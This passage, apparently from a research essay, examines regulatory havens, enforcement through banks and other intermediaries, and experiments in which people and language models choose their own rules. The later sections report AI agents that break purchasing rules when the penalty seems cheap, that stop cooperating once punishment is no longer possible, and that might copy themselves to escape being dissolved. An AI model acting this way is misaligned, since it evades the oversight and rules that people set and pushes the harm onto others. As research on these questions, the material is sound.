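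Milei made a broader offer in the Financial Times on June 4, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). AI agents or robots would operate a "non-human corporation", and human shareholders would be optional. Shareholders could choose which corporate governance law applied to them, but the company would have to disclose its ultimate owners. Milei also promised to leave AI itself unregulated and to keep company taxes competitive. He argued that businesses using AI systems with independent judgment could not exist without limited liability, which caps what owners can lose. To illustrate the risk of operating without it, he cited a 2023 case in which a federal court in California found that a DAO could count as a general partnership, whose partners are personally liable for its debts.

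The bill keeps more people involved than the article suggested. Stanciuc reports from legal analyses of the draft that even the most autonomous company type needs the human representative and the promoter, or founder, plus a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply. The promoter's unlimited liability covers the company's obligations at formation. Directors also remain responsible for the conduct of any AI system they set up or oversee.

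These requirements would protect outsiders less if the promoter's liability covers only obligations from the founding, because it may then not cover harm the company does five years later. A promoter without assets would add little protection in any case. Firms might also start supplying people to fill these roles for a fee, as they already supply directors for shell companies.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that a court can jail a human executive but not an AI system, so an AI-run company could exploit loopholes or take harmful risks with less to deter it (Buenos Aires Herald, *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*). In his view, countries might end up with powerful organizations for whose actions no human decision-maker was directly responsible.

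Milei replied that courts cannot jail ordinary corporations either, and instead fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them. He wrote that an AI agent might respond to the same threats if it "values its own survival, continuity, or resources". He added that autonomous businesses could appear whether or not the law recognized them. A legal category would give officials a named company to monitor, fine or close.

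Milei is right that registration can help an enforcer. An agent's owner who wants to sign contracts and limit liability has a reason to register, and officials then know whom to contact. But operators with the most to hide could still stay unregistered, or register and keep the money in another country. The comparison with ordinary corporations also overlooks their owners and managers, who lose money and jobs when a court dissolves a company. An AI agent that could copy itself and move its funds before the judgment might lose only its name. It is unclear whether such agents would value their survival in the way Milei's argument requires, and the answer could differ between models.

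Argentina also differs from most successful havens, which are usually small and stable. It has about 46 million people and a history of debt defaults and policy reversals, so a business would have to consider whether a later government might repeal the law. The choice of governance law could reduce this worry if it let companies rely on a more trusted legal system, but Argentina would still control whether the company exists.

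Culshaw (2026) reported on September 28, in *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”*, that technology analysts were calling the plan a leap into the void. The plan was still a bill at the time, so the new company types did not yet exist.

### Company forms already in force

DAOs can already register elsewhere. Wyoming passed a law in 2021 that lets a DAO become a limited liability company and leave much of its management to software, and the Marshall Islands followed in 2022. These laws address the problem in the California case, since members of a registered company are generally not liable for its debts. They are written for organizations that have members, and a Wyoming company must keep a registered agent in the state to receive legal papers. An Argentine company run by AI agents would go further than these laws if it had no human shareholders.

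Some legal scholars think ordinary company law may already allow something similar. Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that a person could set up an American limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw as its only member. The idea is largely untested, and many states dissolve a company soon after its last member leaves. Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 that if such companies were possible, competition for registrations would make them nearly impossible for any one government to ban. That would depend on many governments wanting the business. Kahan and Kamar's evidence suggests that most American states did little to attract even ordinary companies.

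### Foreign law inside a data center

Governments have also offered special legal status to data centers. Estonia keeps copies of important state records in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that gives the site protections like an embassy's. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that allows data stored there by foreign customers to remain subject to their home country's law. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law for consultation that would let foreign governments, and companies under agreements with them, run data centers in the kingdom under foreign law.

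These arrangements differ from a flag of convenience because the customer remains under its own country's law. A French ministry that stored its records in such a center would still follow French rules and would be protected against the host's courts. A company could still use the arrangement for arbitrage if it were free to pick a third country's law. The host also controls the electricity and the building, so the customer has to trust the host to keep its promise, as HavenCo had to trust the Bates family.

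Argentina is trying to attract data centers with an incentive package called Super RIGI. An earlier investment program, from 2024, promised large projects 30 years of stable tax rules and access to international arbitration. Arbitration can make a country's promises more believable when it has a weak record of keeping them, because an outside panel can award damages if a later government breaks them.

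### Test regimes inside the European Union

EU countries are all bound by the same AI Act, but they can compete in how they apply it. The Act requires each member state to set up or join a regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops and tests an AI system under official supervision for a limited time. If the company follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be given administrative fines under the Act, though it remains liable for damage it causes to others. It can also use the authority's written report to help show that its system complies.

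A country could therefore attract companies with faster admission, more expert staff or more generous guidance. The first two would help companies comply. Generous guidance could become a form of arbitrage, because a system that satisfies the Act in one member state can generally be sold in all of them. The other countries would then bear part of the risk. The Act gives the European Commission power to set common rules for sandboxes, which limits open differences in their terms. Supervisors could still differ in strictness, as American bank examiners did when they graded the same banks under the same rules.

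## Field tests and measurements of intermediaries as points of enforcement

HavenCo's gambling sites could keep servers on Sealand, but they still had to take payments through banks in their customers' countries. An enforcer who cannot reach a site can therefore try to reach its bank. Researchers have tested how well this works by buying goods from illegal online shops and tracing the payments, and by asking thousands of firms to set up companies that nobody could trace to an owner.

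### When a gatekeeper can do an enforcer's work

A gatekeeper is someone who can prevent misconduct by refusing to take part, such as an accountant who won't approve false accounts. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should hold gatekeepers liable for other people's misconduct that they could have stopped. For liability to be justified, the misconduct must be serious, ordinary penalties must fail to deter it, and gatekeepers must have too little reason of their own to refuse. The law must also be able to make gatekeepers look for misconduct at a reasonable cost. Finally, a wrongdoer refused by one gatekeeper must not be able to find another who will agree.

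The last condition resembles the moving cost in the formal models, because a gatekeeper's power over a customer is limited by what it would cost the customer to replace the gatekeeper. Gilson (1990) applied this to lawyers who might refuse to bring abusive lawsuits. A company with its own legal department can easily judge and replace outside lawyers, so they have less power to stop a lawsuit by refusing to bring it.

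### Tracing the suppliers behind spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected almost a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010. They studied sites selling medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software, and found 69,002 domain names that led to only 45 sales organizations. These organizations ran the shops and paid independent spammers a commission on each sale.

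The researchers then tried to place 120 orders with prepaid Visa cards, and 76 payments went through. Their card issuer told them which bank received each payment. One order for tablets involved a domain name from a Russian registrar, a website in Brazil, a payment page in Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan and a supplier in India.

The 76 payments went to 13 banks. Three of these banks handled the payments for more than 95 percent of the advertised goods, weighted by the amount of spam. This figure assumes that all of an organization's sites used the same bank, which the test orders confirmed with two small exceptions.

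| What a seller needed | Largest supplier's share, by spam volume | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Almost 40% | Less than $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web server | Just over 10% | As little as $30 a month from a host that ignores complaints |
| Bank that accepts card payments | Over 60% | Setup fees and days or weeks of checks |

The banks were a good target because sellers relied on a small number of them and could not easily replace them. Domain registration was also concentrated, with one Russian registrar supplying almost 40 percent of the names, but a seller it cut off could have bought new ones elsewhere within minutes. There were thousands of banks, but few would knowingly accept such risky customers. During another four months of orders, many sellers changed banks, but the researchers found only one bank they hadn't already seen.

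An American enforcer might have struggled to pressure the banks, since the sales were not clearly illegal in the banks' own countries. Levchenko and colleagues therefore suggested that the American banks that issue buyers' cards could refuse certain payments to banks on a blacklist. Researchers could update the list with a few test purchases faster than sellers could find new banks.

### What happened when card networks acted

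In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods, and trademark owners began making test purchases and reporting the results to the card networks. The networks identified the seller's bank and could fine the bank or, as a last resort, exclude it. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales organizations through two years of orders, including some made during this campaign.

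An account that drew a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days. In 69 percent of these cases, the researchers' next successful order went through a different bank, compared with 45 percent when an account disappeared without a complaint. Changing banks was expensive because a seller who lost an account could forfeit the money its bank had held back, in many cases more than $1 million. Banks commonly held back 10 percent of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds.

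The campaign worked best against pirated software. One large software company pursued all the sellers and complained about each new account they opened. By late 2011 a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote, with some exaggeration, that every such sales organization had closed. At least two survived by dropping the complaining company's products and selling other firms' software.

Pharmacies were more resilient than software sellers. When a software account that had drawn complaints disappeared, the researchers could no longer buy from the seller at all in 38 percent of cases. For pharmacies the figure was only 13 percent, slightly lower than for pharmacy accounts that disappeared without a complaint. The samples are small, with 16 software accounts and 32 pharmacy accounts, and trademark owners did not choose their targets at random. Still, the pharmacies were more profitable and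 the complaints against them less thorough, which may help explain the difference.

Many pharmacies hid what they were selling. The share of pharmacy payments carrying a false business category, such as groceries or cosmetics, rose from about 10 percent at the start of the study to close to 70 percent by the end. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Some pharmacies demanded a scan of a new customer's driver's license to keep out test buyers, which also drove away real customers. A spammer who worked for one of these pharmacies complained that only about 10 percent of orders were going through.

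Sellers who tried PayPal or Bitcoin instead had little success, though few shoppers owned bitcoin in 2012. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that cutting off payments also hampered paid services that flood websites with traffic.

### Asking for an untraceable company

Many firms that sell shell companies were not asking customers for identification at a time when illegal pharmacies were. A shell company has no real business but can own property and hold a bank account. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires countries to make sure officials can find out who really owns a shell company. In practice, this usually depends on the firm that forms the company asking for the customer's passport.

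In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies ask customers for proof of identity. They posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and what documents the provider needed. In the basic version, the customer came from a country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In other versions, the customer worked in government procurement in a very corrupt country, came from a country associated with terrorism and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia, or offered extra money for confidentiality. Providers received versions at random, so differences in their answers can be attributed to differences in the emails.

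| Customer (providers mostly outside the United States) | Offered a company without identification | Asked for certified identification | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism-financing risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Offered extra money | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |

In 22 percent of replies across all versions, providers asked for no identification, and in 48 percent they did not ask for proper identification. Fewer providers asked the apparently corrupt customer for certified documents, which the researchers call worrying. But that customer also received fewer replies, and among providers who replied, the share asking for certified documents was almost the same, at 33 percent compared with 34.

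Providers that never replied were rarely being cautious. When the researchers sent them a harmless follow-up asking whether they were still in business, more than 90 percent ignored that too.

Providers in tax havens were much better at asking for identification than those in rich countries. A customer would have had to contact about 25 providers in havens to find one that offered a company without identification, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. In the separate American sample of 1,722 providers, only 10 replies included a request for certified documents. According to Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*, a firm in Belize asked an NPR journalist for identification in 2012, but one in Delaware did not.

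The most likely explanation is that many havens, under pressure from richer countries, had begun to license and inspect these providers, while the United States had not. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the test results with an index of each jurisdiction's laws. Providers asked for identification more often where the laws were stricter, but the index accounted for only 17 percent of the variation, so a jurisdiction's laws are a poor guide to what its providers do.

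Providers responded more to the threat of a penalty when it came from a body that could impose one. Mentioning the American tax authority reduced the share of American providers that offered to set up a company without requiring identification from 11.1 to 7.6 percent, mostly because fewer of them replied. Mentioning FATF penalties to providers elsewhere made no statistically significant difference.

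High average compliance does little to stop a customer who can keep asking different providers. About 8.4 percent of the emails in the international sample led to an offer to provide a company without asking for identification. If responses were independent, someone who contacted 30 providers would have a 93 percent chance of getting at least one such offer. The researchers never completed a purchase, so some providers might have asked for documents later.

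They repeated the test in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new rules. In the second round, 10 percent of emails produced an offer without identification, up from 8.7 percent in the first, and 5.6 percent produced a request for certified documents, down from 9.7 percent. The two rounds used different lists of providers, so the small decline in compliance may not be real, but the results showed no sign of improvement.

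Many governments had meanwhile set up public registers of company owners without checking the entries. Britain's register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven". Britain began to require identity checks in November 2025. The United States passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025.

### Asking for a bank account

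A shell company is much less useful without a bank account, and banks face stricter supervision than the firms that form companies. For a second experiment, the researchers set up 12 real shell companies in places including New Zealand, the Seychelles and Pakistan. They asked roughly 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries to open accounts for these companies, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' article *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021).

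Banks are supposed to examine risky customers more closely, but *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that they treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike. Banks did refuse more often, and fail to reply more often, when a company showed signs of terrorism financing. Claiming yearly revenue of $30 million rather than $500,000 also made little difference, so greed does not explain the results well. The researchers suggest that banks were following routines. If so, banks may be better at applying a simple rule, such as refusing everyone on a list, than at judging which unfamiliar customers are dangerous.

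### How the United States recruited foreign banks

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010, set such a rule for banks. A foreign bank must identify its American customers and report their accounts. If it refuses, whoever pays it interest or dividends from the United States must withhold 30 percent of the payment.

Suppose a Swiss bank earns $40 million a year in interest on American bonds and $3 million from its American customers. If it refused to report, payers would withhold $12 million of the interest each year, four times what those customers bring in. The United States wouldn't have to seize anything in Switzerland, because the money would be withheld before it left the country. The bank could escape by giving up its American investments, but no other market is as large.

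Many countries' privacy laws prohibited banks from sending customers' data to a foreign government. More than 100 governments solved this through agreements with the United States. Most of these agreements let banks report to their own country's tax office, which passes the data to the United States. FATCA later served as a model for the Common Reporting Standard.

De Simone, Lester and Markle (2020), in *Transparency and Tax Evasion*, found that investment in American shares from tax havens fell by between $7.8 billion and $15.3 billion after FATCA. They interpreted this as a decline in Americans investing at home through secret foreign accounts. But they found more money going into houses and art, which banks do not report under FATCA.

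*The Offshore World According to FATCA* (Johannesen, Reck and colleagues, 2023) used the reports that foreign banks file under FATCA to identify about 1.5 million American taxpayers with roughly $4 trillion in foreign accounts in 2018, almost half of it in tax havens. But the Treasury's inspector general for tax concluded in 2018 that the IRS had spent nearly $380 million on FATCA and still wasn't ready to enforce it.

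### Lawful customers and missing hearings

A gatekeeper that faces heavy penalties may turn away innocent people. Suppose a bank earns $2,000 a year from each of 100 similar businesses, and expects one of them to cause a $1 million fine. If it cannot tell which one, it does best to close all 100 accounts. Some foreign banks responded to FATCA by refusing all American customers.

Officials can also exploit this caution. In Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013, the US Justice Department pressured banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other businesses, many of them lawful. It ended the program in 2017 after acknowledging the harm to legitimate businesses, according to the economist James Broughel.

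A business that loses its account this way may never learn what it did wrong or get a chance to respond. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, sees promise in having companies police their business partners, but warns that a badly designed system creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". The campaign against spam shops had a similar weakness, since a card network could get an account closed without a court ruling. A complaint was at least based on a purchase from that seller, however.

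Broughel replies that Operation Choke Point had the wrong target, and that enforcement through intermediaries is legitimate when it targets conduct nobody defends under an openly enacted law. This condition would have protected the gun dealers, but it would not by itself protect the other 99 businesses in the example, because the bank would still have more to fear from keeping a bad customer than from losing good ones. Legislators could reduce the problem by fining banks only for customers they had specific reason to suspect, and by giving customers notice and a right of appeal.

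### Substitutes for an overused chokepoint

Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* why some countries control chokepoints that others need. Global networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries most payment messages between banks in different countries. Governments with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

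Each use of this power gives other countries a reason to build a substitute. Russia set up its own messaging system in 2014, and China opened a payment system for its currency in 2015. If enough banks join these systems, future threats of disconnection will be less effective.

Substitutes can take a long time to become useful. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain created a company called INSTEX to help European firms trade with Iran despite American sanctions. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023, largely because firms doing business in the United States did not want to risk using it. Russia had more success with substitute tankers and insurance, because it had a valuable product and buyers who didn't need Western approval.

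### Which chokepoints held

| Chokepoint | Alternatives | What an uncooperative supplier could lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names for spam shops | Hundreds of registrars, under $1 a name | Little | Sellers switched quickly |
| Card payments for pirated software | Few willing banks, weeks to replace one | Fines or exclusion from the card network | Most sellers appear to have closed |
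| Card payments for online pharmacies | Few willing banks, weeks to replace one | The same, if the network saw through the disguise | Some closed, many changed banks |
| Shell companies | Thousands of providers, one email each | A license in many havens, little in the United States | Untraceable companies stayed available |
| American investments, under FATCA | No market of similar size | 30% of interest and dividends from the United States | Foreign banks widely agreed to report |

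Enforcement worked where the intermediaries had few substitutes and had much more to lose than they could earn from the forbidden customers. A bank's card business, for example, is worth far more than its fees from one software pirate. The pharmacies depended on many of the same banks as the software sellers but withstood enforcement longer, so the enforcer's persistence and the profits at stake also mattered.

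The market for shell companies shows that threatening only some suppliers with large losses isn't enough. Providers in havens had licenses to lose and behaved better, but customers could still buy a shell company from a provider in Delaware. A rule for compute suppliers would have the same weakness if an AI agent could rent from thousands of sellers and only some sellers checked who was renting.

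FATCA overcame this problem because it penalized uncooperative banks wherever they were. Few enforcers could copy it alone. If Guernsey, for example, threatened to withhold 30 percent of its payments to foreign banks, most of them could stop investing there.

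## Laboratory experiments in which people and AI models choose their own rules

In a laboratory, researchers can control how easily people can go elsewhere, which they cannot do when they email company-formation firms. They can make leaving free, offer people one group with penalties and another without, and see which group they end up in.

### The public goods game

Most of these experiments use the public goods game, in which the best choice for each player is bad for the group. In one version, 12 players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all 12, whatever each put in. A token in the pot becomes 1.6 tokens for the group, but only 0.13 of a token comes back to the player who contributed it.

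| | Player contributes 20 | Player contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The other 11 contribute 20 each | 32 tokens | 49.3 tokens |
| The other 11 contribute nothing | 2.7 tokens | 20 tokens |

A player earns 17.3 tokens more by contributing nothing (free riding), whatever the others do. But if everyone free rides, each player ends with 20 tokens instead of 32. When people play repeatedly without penalties, contributions usually start fairly high and decline.

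Now suppose players can pay one token to take three from someone else. If six players each spend a token to punish a free rider, the free rider loses 18 tokens, slightly more than they gained by free riding. But a player who leaves the punishing to others saves a token and still benefits, so people can free ride on punishment too.

### People who could leave the penalties behind

In 2006 Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published an experiment in *Science* in which people could avoid such penalties at no cost. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) reprints it with several follow-ups. The 84 participants played 30 rounds in sets of 12. At the start of each round, they chose between a group without penalties and a group whose members could spend tokens to punish or reward each other, then played the game with whoever had made the same choice. Everyone received another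 20 tokens each round after contributing, so a player earned 52 tokens if everyone contributed fully and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed.

At first this looked like a race to the bottom. Only 36.9 percent of participants chose the group with punishment in the first round. They contributed 12.7 tokens on average, compared with 7.3 in the other group, but punished each other so heavily that they earned less, 38.1 tokens compared with 44.4. Free riders in the group without punishment earned the most, 49.7 tokens, and their number grew in the second round.

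By the last round, 92.9 percent of participants chose the group with punishment. Over the whole experiment, its members contributed an average of 18.3 of their 20 tokens, while members of the other group contributed 2.9.

Free riders in the group without penalties depended on other members' contributions. As those contributions dwindled, the free riders' earnings fell, and from the fifth round on they earned less than people who contributed heavily in the group with punishment. Switching groups was free, but a player who left a fully cooperating group for one where nobody contributed would earn 12 tokens less each round, a loss that worked like a moving cost. People sorted themselves much as Tiebout had expected families to sort themselves among towns, and most preferred the stricter rules.

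Higher earnings drew people to the group with punishment, and it stayed cooperative because newcomers adapted to the members who already contributed and punished. About 13 percent of all participants had joined it in the first round, contributed at least 15 tokens and paid to punish people who gave little. When others switched to this group, 80 percent raised their contributions, and 27 percent went from contributing nothing to contributing everything. About 63 percent also began punishing immediately, although they would have earned more by leaving that to others. Punishing cost little once few people needed it. Toward the end, high contributors who punished earned under 2 percent less than those who didn't.

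### Where the result weakens

Rewards could not replace the threat of punishment in sustaining contributions. In a follow-up, Gürerk offered participants a choice between a group without penalties and a group that allowed only rewards. Contributions in the reward group started fairly high but fell to low levels, apparently because members mostly rewarded people who were already contributing. In another follow-up, participants who learned how earlier groups had fared were less reluctant to choose punishment, and their groups reached full cooperation sooner.

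Newcomers can ruin a cooperative group that has no penalties. Karl-Martin Ehrhart and Claudia Keser reported in 1999 that when people could move between such groups, the more cooperative people kept moving away from free riders, who kept following them.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the 2006 experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023).

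| Laboratory | Chose punishment, first round | Chose punishment, last round | Last-round earnings with punishment | Last-round earnings without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2006) | 37% | 93% | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 45.8 | 41.4 |
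| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 42.6 | 41.3 |

Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford and Warsaw, the difference in earnings was too small to rule out chance, and in Oxford more than a third of participants still chose the group without punishment at the end. The initial reluctance to accept punishment mostly did not reappear. All seven used the original payoffs, so the results don't show how expensive punishing could become before people stopped choosing it.

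Results outside Europe might differ. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran public goods games with 16 groups of participants around the world for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008) and found that many people punished those who had contributed generously. These participants could not choose their rules, but a group that punishes its most generous members would have trouble attracting new ones. *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* (2013) found that even fines too small to make contributing profitable increased cooperation.

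### Language models given the same choice

Most AI agents run on large language models, which are trained to produce text. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of the same model play a version of the 2006 game for 15 rounds. The instructions explained the rules but did not give the models a goal. Five of the nine models tested were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering.

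| Model | Reasoning model? | Chose punishment | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 100% | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% |
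| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7.2% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% |

The o1-mini agents came closest to a race to the bottom. They gradually abandoned the group with punishment and stopped contributing. This earned them an average of 39.8 tokens a round, slightly less than the 40 that players get when nobody contributes, while the GPT-4o agents earned 48.1. About 37 percent of the o1-mini agents' explanations for their choice of group mentioned avoiding risk, 27 percent mentioned simplicity, and 20 percent mentioned free riding.

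A summary of *Corrupted by Reasoning* on the forum LessWrong describes an "increased tendency to escape regulations" in reasoning models. That description fits o1-mini but is too broad for the other reasoning models. At medium effort, o3-mini chose punishment every time, and GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, chose it less often than o3-mini did at high effort. Also, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort were each run only once. The difference in contributions is more consistent, since every non-reasoning model contributed more on average than any reasoning model.

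The models also enforced their rules differently from people. In the 2006 experiment, people used 1.66 punishment tokens for each reward token, but every model in the 2025 study rewarded more than it punished. Gürerk's reward-only groups suggest that cooperation that relies more on rewards could be fragile. Groups made up of copies of one cooperative model would also rarely have included a determined free rider.

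### Whether the finding held for newer models

Nobody appears to have tested newer models on this choice between groups. *Guardrails Between Agents*, a November 2026 paper that reviews experiments on penalties among AI agents, cites only the 2025 study on this choice. Other experiments on cooperation give little support to a simple divide between reasoning models and others.

The evidence was already mixed in 2025. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* found that reasoning models cooperated and enforced norms less across six games. But *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, 2025) found that reasoning models did better than general-purpose models of similar size at sharing a limited resource.

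Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently made the selfish choice in single-round games, with or without reasoning. The same models cooperated much more when they could sign contracts or let a mediator decide for them. In one of the games, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the defector gets 3. If a contract transfers 2 points from a lone defector to the cooperator, defecting against a cooperator yields only 1 point, and cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. So even models that act selfishly may accept a binding rule if it raises their own score.

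Cooperation also changes from one generation of models to the next. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, mostly in repeated games, and found cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Over successive releases, the rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. The rate for Google's models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. The company that made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's reasoning ability was.

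In the ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten. A model that behaves like Gemini 3 Pro may obey a rule only while someone can still punish violations, and a shorter test would not have shown this.

Newer reasoning models also respond strongly to their partners' behavior. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated about 91 percent of the time with generous partners and 18 percent with extortionate ones.

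Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 open-weight models in five kinds of experiment. Swapping the order of two actions in the instructions changed one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. The prompts in the 2025 study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues listed the group without penalties first. When they retold the game as a community project, o1-mini chose punishment about as often as before, but they kept the groups in the same order.

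### Language models as enforcers

The 2006 result depended on people who paid to punish free riders, and punishment seems to work less well among language models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that letting agents punish each other did not raise cooperation in any of its tests. Cooperation fell instead, which the paper attributes to the cost of the penalties rather than to the word used for them.

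In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents that wrote their own rules were reluctant to include penalties. One group required small minimum contributions and declared that any shortfall would be deducted automatically, but the simulation had no such deduction. When an outside program searched for good rules instead, it found one that required agents to spend a token punishing anyone who had contributed less than 10.

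A community of AI agents might therefore choose strict rules and then fail to enforce them. An intermediary may work better than punishment by the members. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes a simulated market of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than costly punishment or a court.

### When the harm falls on someone else

Free riders in the public goods game harm members of their own group, which is why the group without penalties became a bad one to be in. In contrast, when shipowners register their ships in countries with lax rules or companies book profits in tax havens, much of the harm falls on people elsewhere.

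The outcome could be very different if players who left a group still shared its pot. Suppose 12 players contribute fully under the threat of punishment, and one leaves but keeps an equal share of the pot that the other 11 fill. The leaver earns 69.3 tokens, compared with 52 for staying, and the others drop to 49.3 each. If they cannot punish someone who has left, each of them has the same reason to leave, until everyone earns 40. The experimenters also fixed both groups' rules in advance, so neither group could soften its penalties to attract members, as a ship registry or a tax haven can.

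In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants for a company, in a setting where outsiders would bear the harm from broken rules. An environmental rule required certified suppliers for large purchases, and those suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the others. Under identical conditions, compliance rates differed by as much as 46 percentage points between models. Some models treated the rule as binding however it was worded, while others broke it when the penalty was low or the wording sounded less like a command. Stating a penalty could reduce compliance, because a model could then weigh the fine against the savings and decide that breaking the rule was worthwhile. A model that reasons this way might also weigh the cost of moving to escape a rule, but the assistants in this test could not move.

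## Case records of AI companies and computing that crossed borders

The purchasing assistants in that test could not relocate, but the companies that build such models could, in principle. Brian Nussbaum, a former intelligence analyst, expected AI to move offshore much as money has. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has published an essay arguing that the leading American AI companies could not leave the country even if they wanted to.

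### An offshore industry or a locked door

Nussbaum (2023) writes in *Offshore* that AI and illicit money both cross borders almost instantly, and that investigators need help from several governments to follow either one. He imagines a firm that wants to sell election disinformation to a party in a neighboring country, although its own country forbids this. A holding company in Bermuda licenses an algorithm from Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data center in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. Nussbaum adds that shipowners built a worldwide system of lax registration even though ships are huge and anyone can track them, so he expects software to be even harder to control.

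He conceded that the best AI systems of 2023 belonged to large firms with much to lose. His forecast depended on models becoming smaller and cheaper and spreading to less careful owners. Governments would then recruit big technology companies as enforcers, as they had recruited banks to fight money laundering, but he doubted this would work very well.

The comparison with money is imperfect because money can sit in a Guernsey account for years, while an AI service, like HavenCo's servers, has to keep running somewhere. Nussbaum's imaginary firm depends on suppliers in several countries, any of which could cut it off.

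Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* considers a company that wants to escape the American government's influence entirely. The company would have to take almost everything with it. Renting from an American cloud provider's foreign data centers would not be enough, because officials could still give orders to the provider.

| What would have to leave | How the government could respond | The company's fallback |
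|---|---|---|
| Chips | Use export rules, which apply even when a company ships its own hardware abroad | Buy new chips abroad, from makers that Washington can also pressure |
| Money | Use emergency powers to block transactions that involve a foreign interest | Use foreign banks, nearly all of which want to keep their American business |
| Model weights | Block the transfer and prosecute the executives | Smuggle them out, though a strong model that appears without a long training run would look suspicious |
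| Staff | Do little to stop individuals who leave with their own savings | Rebuild from memory, probably too slowly to compete |

The president could use these powers without asking Congress. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but a leading AI company would need millions. The essay compares such a departure to the weapons maker Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and predicts that officials of both parties would want to stop it. Redwood Research concludes that AI companies cannot gain leverage by threatening to relocate.

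The two predictions mostly concern different actors. Nussbaum worried about small operators with cheap models, while Redwood's essay covers a handful of companies with billions of dollars of hardware. Both could be right, in which case the main uncertainty is how long only the large companies will have the most dangerous capabilities.

### How Washington shut off two models

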